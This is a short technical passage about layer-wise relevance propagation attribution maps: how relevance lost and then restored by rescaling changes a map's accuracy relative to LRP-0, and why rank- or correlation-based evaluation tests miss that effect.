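Losing about a third of the relevance makes the map more accurate here, and restoring the total makes it less accurate again. Losing four fifths makes the map less accurate than LRP-0's, and restoring the total then makes it much more accurate. One small network can't show which case is typical. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on trained networks, using a measure such as infidelity that depends on the size of the relevances. Most tests in use rely on rankings or correlations, which rescaling doesn't change, so they would miss the effect of the total.
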